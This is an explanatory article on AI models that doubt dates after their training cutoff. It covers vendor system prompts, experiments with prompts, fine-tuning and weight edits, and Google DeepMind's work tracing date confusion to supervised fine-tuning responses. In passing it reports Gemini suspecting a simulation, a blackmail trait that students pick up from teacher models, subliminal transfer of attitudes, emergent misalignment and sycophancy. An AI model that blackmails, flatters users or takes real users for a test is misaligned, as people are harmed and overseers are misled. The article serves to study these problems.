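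The same passage has a third clause, which restricts the model to facts in the supplied context. Google's separate guide to Gemini 3 for cloud customers explains that the model may go back to its training data if a prompt contradicts what it has learned, for example by claiming that crabs are fictional. Google is thinking of made-up scenarios, but a true report from after the cutoff can contradict the training data too. A company that uses Gemini to summarise news could therefore add the clause to stop it from disputing the articles. The model would then repeat a false article just as readily, since the clause also tells it not to use its own knowledge or "common sense". That may be acceptable in a summarising tool, but not in an assistant that people ask whether a story is true.

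Anthropic goes further in telling its model how to behave after the cutoff. Its prompt for Claude 4, which Willison examined in May 2025, had a line near the top where software fills in the current date. Its 2026 prompts give the date in a paragraph about the cutoff. Anthropic tells Claude Opus 4.7 to answer as "a highly informed individual in January 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date. With this instruction, Anthropic presents the gap between the cutoff and the current date as normal. A person in that position would expect to have missed some news and would have no reason to call the other speaker a liar.

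The rest of the paragraph covers specific cases. When someone asks about a current officeholder, Claude should give its latest information, warn that this may be out of date and suggest a web search. When a user makes a claim about events after its cutoff and search is off, Claude should neither agree nor disagree. It shouldn't mention its cutoff unless it is relevant to the question.

Between the February 2026 prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the April prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed the cutoff date in this paragraph and kept the other instructions. By 9 November it had shortened the Opus 4.7 version from about 250 words to about 140, according to its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). (The page is from the Indonesian documentation, but the prompts are in English.) Most of the instructions remain, but one is narrower. In April, Claude was told to avoid "agreeing with or denying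 claims about things that happened after January 2026", while the November rule covers only later claims that Claude "can't verify without search". Claude can therefore now confirm an event if something else in its context establishes it.

Anthropic's prompt for a newer model, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the end of May 2026 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and includes a notice about the suspension of two Claude models that June. The April wording of the rule against agreeing with claims about events after the cutoff would have conflicted with the instruction to confirm the suspension. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed the rule for this reason.

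Both November prompts also include a warning that a user can switch models during a conversation, so earlier messages with a different cutoff may be accurate. Without that warning, a model could take the conflicting dates as a sign that someone had tampered with the conversation.

Anthropic also uses the prompt to update the model on Anthropic's own products. Between 30 October and 9 November, it replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2 in Opus 5's list of current models. This prevents outdated answers about a subject users often raise, but it works only for facts that someone updates by hand.

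According to Anthropic, these prompts apply only to Claude's website and apps, not to the API, so a developer who uses the API has to supply the date and any advice about it. The published text is only one version, used in some chats with web search off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on, in which Claude is most likely to be given recent news.

Some open models get the date automatically. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 3, for example, gets it in the system prompt. A date line alone doesn't include instructions for handling events after the model's cutoff, so its effect depends on what the model learned about such lines in training.

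### Training a model to read the date line

Google and Anthropic publish their instructions without test results. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a controlled test of a much simpler prompt on OLMo2-1B. They fine-tuned the model twice on the same examples, once unchanged and once with the system prompt "The current year is 2023" added. They then tested both models with system prompts naming each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. For each prompt, they measured the model's declarative year, which is the year it states, and its associative year, which is the year at which its verbs change tense.

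After ordinary fine-tuning, the stated year matched the year in the prompt in 50.7% of cases and was off by an average of 6.82 years. After fine-tuning with the system prompt, it matched in 94.6% of cases, with an average error of 0.45 years. The associative year matched in only 1.4% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7% after fine-tuning with the system prompt.

A table of results for twelve models in the same paper gives slightly different numbers for these two: 51.3% and 94.0% for the stated year, and 1.1% and 2.0% for verb tense. The differences are only one or two target years out of 351, which a second run of the test could easily produce, and they don't affect the conclusions.

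The system prompt used in fine-tuning always gave the year as 2023. A model could have done well on those examples by ignoring the year in the prompt, because ordinary fine-tuning already taught it to answer 2023. Yet when the prompt later gave a different year, the model nearly always answered with that year, so it had learned to take the year from the prompt.

Part of the improvement may come from the small model learning to pay attention to system prompts in general, which fine-tuning with any system prompt could teach. Fine-tuning a third model with a system prompt on another subject would separate this effect from learning to use the date line specifically. The distinction matters little to a developer, since either kind of learning makes the date line work.

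The 50.7% is easy to misread as the share of correct answers. The stated year is a rounded average over ten prompts, so one wrong answer can turn nine right ones into a miss. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, for example, the ordinary model's average was 1992. Eight answers of 1988 and one of 2023 would produce exactly that. (For this target, at least one of the ten questions got no year at all.)

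Averaging can hide wrong answers when the target year is close to 2023. If the prompt gives 2025 and one answer in ten is still 2023, the average is 2024.8, which rounds to 2025 and counts as a success. Occasional wrong answers therefore affect the score more for distant years than for the near ones that matter in practice. Neither 50.7% nor 94.6% estimates how often a user would get the right year.

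The 1.7% for verb tense corresponds to six matches out of 351 target years. Whatever year the prompt gave, the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so only the twelve targets in that range could match. The prompt therefore failed for every target outside the range but worked for half of those within it. A model whose associative year never moved would have matched only one target.

The team also tried prompts on ten other models, which it did not fine-tune with a date line for this test. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

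| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Verb-tense year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

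Five of the ten models matched the stated year for all or nearly all targets, so a date line alone can be enough. Model size doesn't explain which ones succeeded, since the largest Gemma model did far worse than the 12B version. The reason for that gap is unclear, although the averaging rule could make a few stray answers look like a general failure.

A prompt can sometimes change verb tense. Qwen3.5-27B changed tense at the right year for 187 targets (53.3%), most of which must lie decades from the present. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-2B, verb tense matched the target year more often than the stated year did. The near-total failure in OLMo2-1B is therefore not typical of all models. The wider results still support the team's main claim that the stated year and the year at which tense changes can move independently, because a model that states the right year every time may change tense at the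 right year in 1% of cases or in more than half.

### Moving every year in the fine-tuning data

A system prompt has to be present in every conversation, whereas fine-tuning can change the model's default. To see how far fine-tuning can go, van Adrichem and colleagues took the same fine-tuning examples and added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999. With a constant of 35, an example about the Moon landing would place it in 2004. They fine-tuned eight models this way, using constants that should have moved the year 2023 to targets between 1988 and 2223. They then tested the models without a date in the prompt.

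| Target year | Stated year | Verb-tense year | Associative cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 0.72 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 0.49 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 0.58 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 0.47 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 0.81 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 1.24 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 1.52 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 0.31 |

The stated year followed the shift in all eight models, though in one it was off by one year. The associative year matched the target exactly only for 2029, but it was within three years for 2017 and 2041. The team took this as a sign that fine-tuning can move the associative year over a wider range than prompting can.

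The result for 2017 doesn't support that reading, because all four models with targets before 2023 changed tense at 2020, and 2017 is just the closest of those targets to 2020. The later targets look more promising, since the associative year moved to 2029, 2040 and 2050, though it fell back to 2022 for the most distant target.

The last column gives a reason to doubt even those. The associative year marks only the first change of tense, so it doesn't register what happens afterwards. The team therefore added a second measure, the associative cross-entropy, which covers every year in the range. For a target year *c*,

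ACE = −(1/351) × Σ log P(correct tense | *y*), summed over the years *y* from 1900 to 2250,

where the correct tense is the past for years before *c* and the present or future from *c* onwards. A model that gives the correct tense a probability of 100% in every year scores 0. With natural logarithms, one that splits its probability evenly between the tenses scores 0.69.

The model with the target 2041 scored 1.24, much worse than an even split, although it first changed tense just one year early. It correctly preferred the past tense from 1900 to 2039, so each of those 140 years adds at most 0.69 to the sum. The years 2040 to 2250 must account for the rest of the total of 1.24 × 351, which means the model's probability for the correct tense in those years averaged at most about 20% (as a geometric mean). It must have changed to the present or future tense around 2040 and then gone back to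 the past tense for many later years.

The same calculation gives a maximum of about 12% for the target 2058 and about 42% for 2029, the one exact match. Fine-tuning on shifted years disturbed these models' verb tenses, but it did not make them consistently treat 2029, 2041 or 2058 as the present year. One possible cause is a general preference for the past tense after fine-tuning. In the team's test with named events, the fine-tuned OLMo2 models preferred the past tense more strongly than the base models. Such a preference would also explain the low score for 2223, because the past tense is correct there in all but the last 28 years of the range.

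This method is unsuitable for a real product because a two-year shift would teach the model that people first walked on the Moon in 1971, and would turn a request for a 1,500-word essay into one for 1,502 words. The experiment is still useful because it suggests that a developer who wants the model to assume a later year by default should first look at the years in the fine-tuning examples.

### Editing the weights

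Weight editing tries to change one piece of a model's knowledge by directly calculating the necessary adjustment to its weights. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two such methods, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), both by Kevin Meng and co-workers.

ROME treats part of a layer as a lookup table. When the model reads a phrase such as "The current year is", it produces a characteristic pattern of activations, and a matrix of weights *W* turns that pattern into information that later layers use to choose the next word. ROME calculates what information would lead the model to the new answer and changes the matrix to

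*W*′ = *W* + *u v*ᵀ.

Here *v* is a list of numbers chosen to respond strongly to the pattern for this phrase and weakly to others, and *u* is the change in the output. The layer's output for most other phrases barely changes. MEMIT applies the same idea to many associations at once and spreads the change over several layers.

The team used ROME for the stated year, since "the current year is 2041" looks like a single fact. They edited one layer of a fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, using prompts that ended in "The current year is". For verb tense they used MEMIT, because the model has to link one range of years to the past tense and another to the present or future. They applied that edit to layers 7 to 10, using openings such as "In [year] he" and "During [year] they". The test used different wording, so memorising the edited phrases could not explain a good result.

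| Target year | After ROME: stated year | After ROME: verb-tense year | After MEMIT: stated year | After MEMIT: verb-tense year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2023 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2023 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2022 | 2023 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2023 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2020 | 2023 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2022 | 2023 | 2060 |
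| 2223 | 2223 | 2020 | 2022 | 2223 |

Each edit worked as designed. ROME changed the stated year to the target in all eight models. MEMIT moved the associative year to within six years of the target in all eight, and to the exact target in five. The MEMIT-edited models had cross-entropy scores between 0.00 and 0.10, so they used the correct tense across almost the whole range, unlike the models fine-tuned on shifted data.

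Neither edit affected the other year much, and the way the methods work suggests why. ROME attaches a new answer to the pattern for "the current year is". A sentence that begins "In 2030 there" doesn't produce that pattern, so the model doesn't retrieve the new answer when it chooses a verb. MEMIT changes what the model retrieves when it reads a particular year, but the question "What year is it?" doesn't contain one.

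The MEMIT edit used 80% of the years between the old and new present, plus 20 earlier years and 25 later ones. For the target 2029, that left out most of the 221 years from 2030 to 2250, yet the model's cross-entropy over the full range was only 0.09, so the edit must have carried over to years it did not include. This fits the team's earlier finding that a single direction in the activations controls whether the model treats a year as past. It also means that verb tense is less firmly fixed than the prompting results suggest.

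A developer could try both edits on the same model, or combine the MEMIT edit with a date line in the prompt. The published comparison includes neither combination, so its finding that no method changes both years applies to each method used alone. The comparison also doesn't show whether the edits harmed the model in other ways, such as by making it write about the 1990s in the future tense after an edit to 1988.

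Even if the weight edits worked together without side effects, they would be an awkward remedy because they only replace one fixed year with another. Somebody would have to repeat the edit every January for as long as the model was in use, while software can easily update a date line in the prompt every day.

### The shift that deployment requires

A model in ordinary use has to move its assumed current year forward by perhaps one to three years. For OLMo2, whose data ends in 2023, that means 2024, 2025 and 2026. These are three of the 351 targets, or less than 1%, so the overall percentages barely reflect results for them. The eight targets for fine-tuning and weight editing don't include these years either. The closest are 2017 and 2029.

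Distant target years are useful for finding out how a model works, because a model that gives the year as 2223 can't have done so by accident. But they are far outside its training data, and a model may follow a date line more easily when it gives next year than when it gives a year two centuries away. The handful of matches between 2019 and 2030 hint at this for verb tense. Results for each year would settle the question for these models, and the team must have them, since it ran every target.

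The models were small. All the fine-tuning and weight-edit experiments used a model with one billion weights, and the largest model in the prompting tests had 27 billion. The leading commercial models are probably much larger and have had far more fine-tuning, in many cases with system prompts that contain a date, so they may well follow a date line more reliably. But size alone may not be enough, because Gemma's results were erratic and its largest model did worse than a smaller one.

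It is also unclear how much verb tense matters to users. The test gives the model only a bare phrase, while a real conversation contains other clues. For example, a model summarising an article written in the past tense can copy the article's tense. If the associative year affects only phrases without context, developers can leave it alone. If it also affects whether a model treats last month's events as still to come, a date line that corrects only the stated year leaves an important fault in place. No experiment has yet shown whether verb tense is connected to date disbelief.

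In all of these tests the model either named a year or chose a verb. None gave it a true report from after its cutoff and checked whether it believed it. A model can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, as Gemini 2.5 did when it gave the date as 3 April 2025 but treated events from that March as still to come. Training a model to repeat the year in its prompt could raise its score from 50.7% to 94.6% without changing how it responds when a user shows it news from after its cutoff.

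## How fine-tuning examples teach a model to reject recent dates

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has tested whether Gemini treats documents from after its cutoff as believable. This is closer to what users complain about than tests of which year a model states or which verb tense it uses. In June 2026 the team reported that Gemini's tendency to question these documents comes largely from the example responses in its supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Deleting the most relevant responses hardly reduced this tendency, but replacing them with other models' responses did. The team describes its posts as informal updates and these results as preliminary.

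### Traits that appear before reinforcement learning

After SFT, developers usually train a chat model further with reinforcement learning. To remove a bad habit, they first need to know in which stage the model learns it.

Google DeepMind investigated this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team fine-tuned the pre-trained version of each model on Google's own mixture of examples for Gemini, with no further training, and compared the results with the production versions, which had gone through every training stage. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task where the model could cheat. The team also used 50,000 anonymised prompts from AI Studio users and had other language models look for unwanted behaviour in the responses, though it warns that many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

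The SFT-only models scored much like the production models throughout, so the team attributes most of these traits to pre-training and SFT. The team does not extend this claim to other companies' models and warns that future versions of Gemini may differ.

The team's next post reports date confusion in Gemini 3 Flash after supervised fine-tuning alone, so one commenter's two objections to the earlier finding don't matter much for dates. The commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be ineffective, and that the tests may miss the traits it does change. If so, the finding is more about Google's methods than about reinforcement learning in general.

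Results from other model families offer some support. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on contested subjects. When a small Llama model was trained on real chatbot conversations, its average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. It usually changed the models' stances less, though one version raised support on climate change by 27 points. Its effect was larger when the two responses in a pair expressed clearly different values. This later stage might therefore also correct a model's disbelief of recent dates, if its examples pair a response that accepts a date with one that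 rejects it.

### Four sets of responses to the same prompts

The team's date test consists of 800 requests for summaries of 2026 documents. Another language model checks the reasoning and answer in each response for doubt that it really is 2026, and the score is the percentage of responses that contain such doubt. A response with a perfect summary still counts as confused if its reasoning contains doubt about the date.

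The team doesn't say whether the documents are real or invented, or whether the prompts also gave the current date. Even if a model had good reason to doubt an invented news story, it would have no good reason to doubt the year.

To find the cause of date confusion, Google DeepMind compared the training of two models. Gemini 3 Flash has date confusion after its own supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while Ai2's open model Olmo 3 doesn't after its own. The two training processes differ in their base models, their fine-tuning prompts and the responses to those prompts. By swapping one of these at a time, the team could see which one date confusion depends on.

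The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning set and prepared four sets of responses to them. The first contained the responses Olmo had learned from, which came from two reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For the other three, the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, answer each prompt once. The team then fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

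Date confusion persisted in the model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses but not in the one trained on Olmo's. The results for Kimi and GLM followed the same pattern as Olmo's. The team gives the rates only in charts and describes the direction of each change in the text, so where the confusion did not persist, it may have disappeared or fallen to a low level.

All four models had the same pre-training and were trained on the same prompts, so the difference must come from the responses. The model trained on Olmo's responses largely stopped doubting the date, although its knowledge still ended in January 2025. An old cutoff alone therefore doesn't make a model reject later dates.

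The team also tested the teachers, the models that wrote the responses. Teachers with more date confusion generally had students with more of it, and every teacher that the team compared with its student was the more confused of the two. Kimi and GLM must therefore have shown at least a little date confusion. On blackmail, another trait the team studied, the students scored higher than their teachers. The team took this contrast as evidence that students don't simply copy all of a teacher's traits.

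The third trait, the distress Gemini expresses when someone repeatedly tells it that it's wrong, decreased when the team switched from Google's prompts to Olmo's. It made little difference which model had written the responses. The three traits responded differently, so a change that reduces one may have no effect on another.

### Mixing, replacing and deleting responses

The team next combined Gemini's responses with Olmo's. In the simplest version, it chose one of the two responses at random for each prompt. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses.

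The team regards this as mild evidence that the trait depends on something spread across many examples. But a random half of the 10,000 prompts also contains about half of the date-related prompts, so the smooth rise would look much the same if only the responses about dates mattered.

The next experiment tested those responses directly. A language model picked out the 734 prompts (7.3% of the set) for which Gemini's response, Olmo's response or both mentioned a date. The choice of teacher for these prompts determined the level of date confusion. If every prompt counted equally, swapping the responses to this group would have moved date confusion only about 7% of the way from one teacher's result to the other's.

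| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Deleted | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo | No |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |

The result depended on which teacher wrote the responses to the date prompts or, when the training set included no such responses, on which teacher wrote the rest. The third row matters most to a developer because it represents the usual way of cleaning a training set, which is to remove the examples connected with the problem. The model still learned the habit of rejecting recent dates, from 9,266 responses in which neither teacher had mentioned a date.

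Like the refusals, two other groups of prompts had no such influence on date confusion: the 540 with a role-playing response and the 2,327 with a response that mentioned possibly being in a simulation.

The simulation result is surprising, because in the reasoning that users have published, Gemini often moves from an unexpected date to the idea of a simulation. Perhaps the model doubts the date first and then looks for an explanation. The group may also be a poor measure of real suspicion. It contains almost a quarter of a general set of prompts, so the language model that sorted them probably counted many harmless mentions.

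Blackmail had a wider range of causes. Almost every group affected it, including one that made up less than 1% of the set. Date confusion should be easier to correct, since a developer can focus on examples that involve dates.

The team writes that it doesn't know which of the 734 Gemini responses, or which features of them, teach the trait. It doesn't report how many express doubt about the year, and a response could have entered the group just by mentioning a medieval battle. The source of the trait might be a few dozen passages in which Gemini argues that a date lies in the future, or a habit of checking every date against an assumed present.

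### Why replacement works when deletion fails

Deleting the date prompts leaves the model with no direct examples of how to treat a date. When it later reads a document from 2026, it must rely on what it learned elsewhere, all of which came from Gemini. The team describes this as related behaviour "leaking in" to fill the gap. Replacement instead gives the model several hundred ordinary responses to learn from.

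A developer who finds examples in which a model rejects a date should therefore replace them with examples of normal behaviour. The experiment suggests that the replacements needn't be elaborate. The responses from QwQ and DeepSeek R1 were generated to train Olmo as a general assistant and weren't chosen to teach it to accept recent dates. Responses written for that purpose might work better, but designing them is a separate problem.

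Here the fine-tuning examples changed whether the model accepted a year in a document as true. In the OLMo2 experiments, shifting every year in the examples instead changed the year the model gave.

The result also shows a weakness in training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Attribution methods usually predict the effect of removing a few examples. If many parts of the data can each produce the behaviour, removing any one of them changes nothing, and the method may attribute the behaviour to none of them. Swapping responses avoids this problem because the developer can change a large part of the data while keeping the prompts the same. It also changes the trained model more than deletion does, which makes an effect easier to detect.

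### Seven possible explanations

Before the experiments, Google DeepMind listed seven reasons why filtering might fail. The results weaken most of them, at least for date confusion.

| Explanation | Where the trait would come from | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Mild examples that the filter misses | Still plausible |
| Subliminal learning | Hidden patterns in text by a teacher that began training from the same weights | Weakened, since the teacher and student began from different weights |
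| Persona from pre-training | The model learns that it is Gemini and acts as its pre-training text describes Gemini | Simple versions weakened, since three Gemini traits behaved in three ways |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The model infers what sort of assistant would write these responses, and that assistant doubts dates | Still plausible |
| Gaps in the prompts | The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on its pre-training | Weakened, since different responses to the same prompts changed the result |
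| Harmful prompts | Some prompts cause the trait whatever the response | Weakened for the same reason |
| Fixed by pre-training | Any fine-tuning would produce the trait | Contradicted by the result with Olmo's responses |

In the original experiments on subliminal learning, a model passed on a preference through unrelated text, but only to models that had started from the same weights. The team's teacher and student had different starting weights, which rules out that form of subliminal learning. However, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which a teacher passed attitudes to models of other families through an ordinary set of prompts and responses, even when the researchers paraphrased the whole set. Gemini 3.1 Pro could pass on its doubts in a similar way, through patterns that neither a person nor a filter would detect.

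The timing of complaints is another reason to doubt that the model learned this persona in pre-training. The best-known complaints about Gemini doubting the year began in April 2025, three months after the training data for Gemini 3 Flash ends. The model can hardly have learned from them that Gemini doubts the date, though a model with a later cutoff, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, could have.

The two remaining explanations are hard to separate. Suppose Gemini often treats unfamiliar claims with slight suspicion, even when no date is involved. After deletion, a model might extend this suspicion directly to dates, or it might infer from it that the assistant is a character who expects tricks. Replacement would work in either case, because the direct examples would outweigh the slightly suspicious ones in the first and make such a character less likely in the second.

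An experiment could test whether the cause is simple generalisation or the model inferring a character from the responses as a whole. It would delete the date prompts again and rewrite the other 9,266 responses to remove every sign of suspicion while keeping Gemini's style. If date confusion persisted, simple generalisation would look much less likely. The result matters to developers because a sufficiently sensitive filter would eventually work under simple generalisation, but better filters may never be enough if the model infers a character.

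### Does deletion always fail?

Filtering works in some other cases, including "emergent misalignment", where fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored such examples by their estimated influence and retrained models without the highest-scoring ones, which could weaken the bad behaviour substantially. A simpler method, scoring examples by how harmful they looked, also identified examples that contributed to the behaviour.

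Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, was much harder to reduce. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 60,000 examples from the preference data did not reduce it at all. Xiao and Aranguri, who invented the method used to select those examples, had earlier cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63% when they deleted 30,000 examples. The later paper concludes that the causes of sycophancy are spread thinly through the data.

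Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the next post in the team's series, describes an intermediate case. The team noticed that more than a fifth of the new example conversations it had written for Gemini 3 Flash began with emotional reassurance. After it deleted those and retrained the model, the share of the model's own answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. The same procedure reduced the share that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise from 52% to 41%. The model may have opened some answers in these ways before it saw any of the new examples, so deletion could have removed more of the examples' effect than these drops suggest.

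Deleting examples seems to work best when a recognisable batch of them causes the behaviour and the rest of the data doesn't support it. The date prompts have a strong effect on date confusion, which is why replacing them works, but the remaining Gemini responses are enough to cause it on their own.

Deleting whole examples may also be too crude. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that attribution methods worked inconsistently across models and traits, but that filtering individual tokens worked much better than filtering whole examples. A similar approach for dates, which nobody is known to have tried, would keep a response but not train on the sentences that doubt the year.

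### What replacement may cost

Fine-tuning a student model on another model's responses can damage the student's abilities. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested this by having two models rewrite the same answers. One was the student itself, a small Qwen model, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The student learned the intended trait more strongly from GPT-4.1's versions, but it then did worse on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered its score, while those by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as its own. The damage apparently depended on how closely the text resembled the student's own writing, and using a stronger teacher did not prevent it.

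Training Gemini on responses from Kimi or DeepSeek could do the same damage. A developer could probably limit the damage by replacing only the date prompts. De la Fuente and Conmy found that another Qwen model recovered most of its lost ability when they mixed its own answers to unrelated prompts into the training from the start. When they added those answers only afterwards, the model's ability also recovered, but the trait they had trained into it faded.

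The arrangement that prevented date confusion resembles the successful mixture. About 93% of its responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a close relative of the student, and only the responses to date prompts came from elsewhere. But Google DeepMind reports no ability tests for this arrangement, so the size of any loss in ability is unknown.

### One model family and one test

All the mixing experiments used one student, Gemini 3 Flash, and one measure of date confusion. For most groups of prompts, the team did one training run for each of four arrangements, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller effects. Chance is less likely to explain the main result, that Gemini's responses to the date prompts were enough to produce the trait and Olmo's were enough to prevent it.

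The test also covers only one task, summarising articles. A model that accepts a 2026 date in an article it summarises could still reject the same date when a user states it in conversation, or dismiss search results that report surprising news.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post questioned whether date disbelief is peculiar to Gemini. In a quick test, they compared Qwen3.5-27B with two of Google's open models, Gemma3-27B and Gemma4-31B, and found that the Gemma models showed date disbelief, but not much more than Qwen. The commenter gave no rates and asked the team to publish some or all of its 800 prompts, which suggests that the test used different ones.

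If the observation holds, date disbelief is more widespread than the team's comparison implies. This would fit the team's finding that Kimi and GLM scored higher than their students. It would also be consistent with the experiments on responses, since Qwen could have learned the habit from its own fine-tuning examples. But developers couldn't rely on a model's family to judge whether its responses are safe to learn from. QwQ-32B, one of the two models behind the Olmo responses that prevented the trait, comes from the same company as Qwen3.5. A developer would have to test each candidate teacher on recent dates, and preferably read its responses too.

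No replication of the date experiments is known. Google DeepMind's review of its safety research, Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, lists the post on filtering but no later experiment on dates. Later papers on filtering have studied other traits. Outsiders can't repeat the work exactly, because Google hasn't released the base model of Gemini 3 Flash. They could run the same comparison on an open base model by taking Olmo's public prompts and generating responses from two teachers, one that doubts recent dates and one that doesn't.

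## Training a model to expect a gap after its cutoff

Replacing the responses that reject recent dates changes a model's behaviour without teaching it why those dates are normal. Another approach is to teach the reason, which is that people always use a model after its training data ends. A commenter on the February 2026 blog post about Gemini's hypothetical present suggested writing a document about what it is like to be an AI model. It would include a warning that the model's knowledge will at some point be months old, and that search results will then be about as surprising as the news would be to a person who had spent those months isolated in a cave.

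The cave comparison gives the model a pattern it has probably already learned. In the many accounts of returning sailors, polar explorers and released prisoners, people usually ask what they have missed and rarely claim that the newspapers are fake. The document would apply this pattern to the model's own position. Unlike a model, someone leaving a cave usually has a rough idea of how long they were inside, so the document should also give the usual range of the gap, from a few months to two or three years.

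Nobody is known to have tested this proposal on dates. The case for it rests on experiments with other traits.

### What developers' documents cover

The commenter didn't recall a passage about this in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. The January 2026 version appears to have none. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) does name a model's limited knowledge of itself, or of the setting in which people use it, as one of the main causes of unsafe or unhelpful behaviour. It tells Claude that Claude may lack lasting memory, that many copies of Claude can run at once, and that earlier Claude models exist. Anthropic also promises there to tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation. The gap after the cutoff would fit among these facts, and it affects many ordinary conversations.

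Some of the general advice would help with a surprising date. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and to be more sceptical of unreliable websites than of well-established tools. They also suggest that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message before it decides how to respond. If the message gives a date one year after the cutoff, nearly all of those people would be telling the truth.

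However, the same document could reinforce a model's existing doubts about the date. Askell and colleagues warn that training environments can be hard to tell apart from real use. They sensibly conclude that Claude should act as if the consequences may be real, but the warning could still encourage a model to treat a 2026 date as part of a training exercise. A sentence about the deployment gap would give the model a more likely explanation for the date. Anthropic mentions cutoffs in the system prompts for its apps, but developers who use the API don't get those prompts.

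OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to the constitution, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). This principle supports adding a caveat to an old fact, but it doesn't by itself give a model a reason to expect a date after its cutoff. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a target that OpenAI can train towards and evaluate against, so a sentence about dates in the Spec could affect both training and testing.

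A sentence about the gap can give the model a rule or an explanation, and the choice affects how the model handles unexpected dates. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, so the company mostly explains principles instead. "Accept the date in the prompt" is such a rule, and it fails when the date contains a typo. A model that has learned that people typically use it some months or years after its data ends can accept 2027 and question 2926.

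Askell and colleagues add that even narrow training can change a model's overall view of itself. They give the example of a model that must recommend professional help in every emotional conversation and learns to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the user. A model trained to accept every date might likewise learn that it should accept every claim.

### How a document gets into training

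The simplest way is to add the document to the training data as text to predict. The model then learns it like any other text, by adjusting its weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. A single page would have little effect among trillions of tokens. Developers can instead have a model write thousands of documents that state the same fact or take it for granted. For the deployment gap, these could include a help page about cutoffs, a news story about a company that still uses a two-year-old model, and an engineer's notes on a model that looked up the current version of a program. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning, or midtraining when it comes between pre-training and the later training that produces an assistant.

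A developer can also use the document to generate training responses. A model answers a set of prompts with the document in its context, and the developer fine-tunes on the answers with the document removed. The fine-tuned model learns to respond the same way without the document.

A model can use the same guide to grade responses, so that later training favours the better ones. But the grader has a training cutoff too. If it also treats recent dates as suspect, it will mark down the responses that accept them. The developer should give the grader the true date and any recent facts it needs.

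Anthropic already uses its constitution in all of these ways. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the constitution is part of Claude's training data and that Claude models use it to generate more training data, including simulated chats. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) adds that Anthropic uses it to rank responses. The practice has continued at least in outline, since Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed for the values in the constitution. Anthropic could probably add a paragraph about the deployment gap without changing its methods.

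### What synthetic documents have changed

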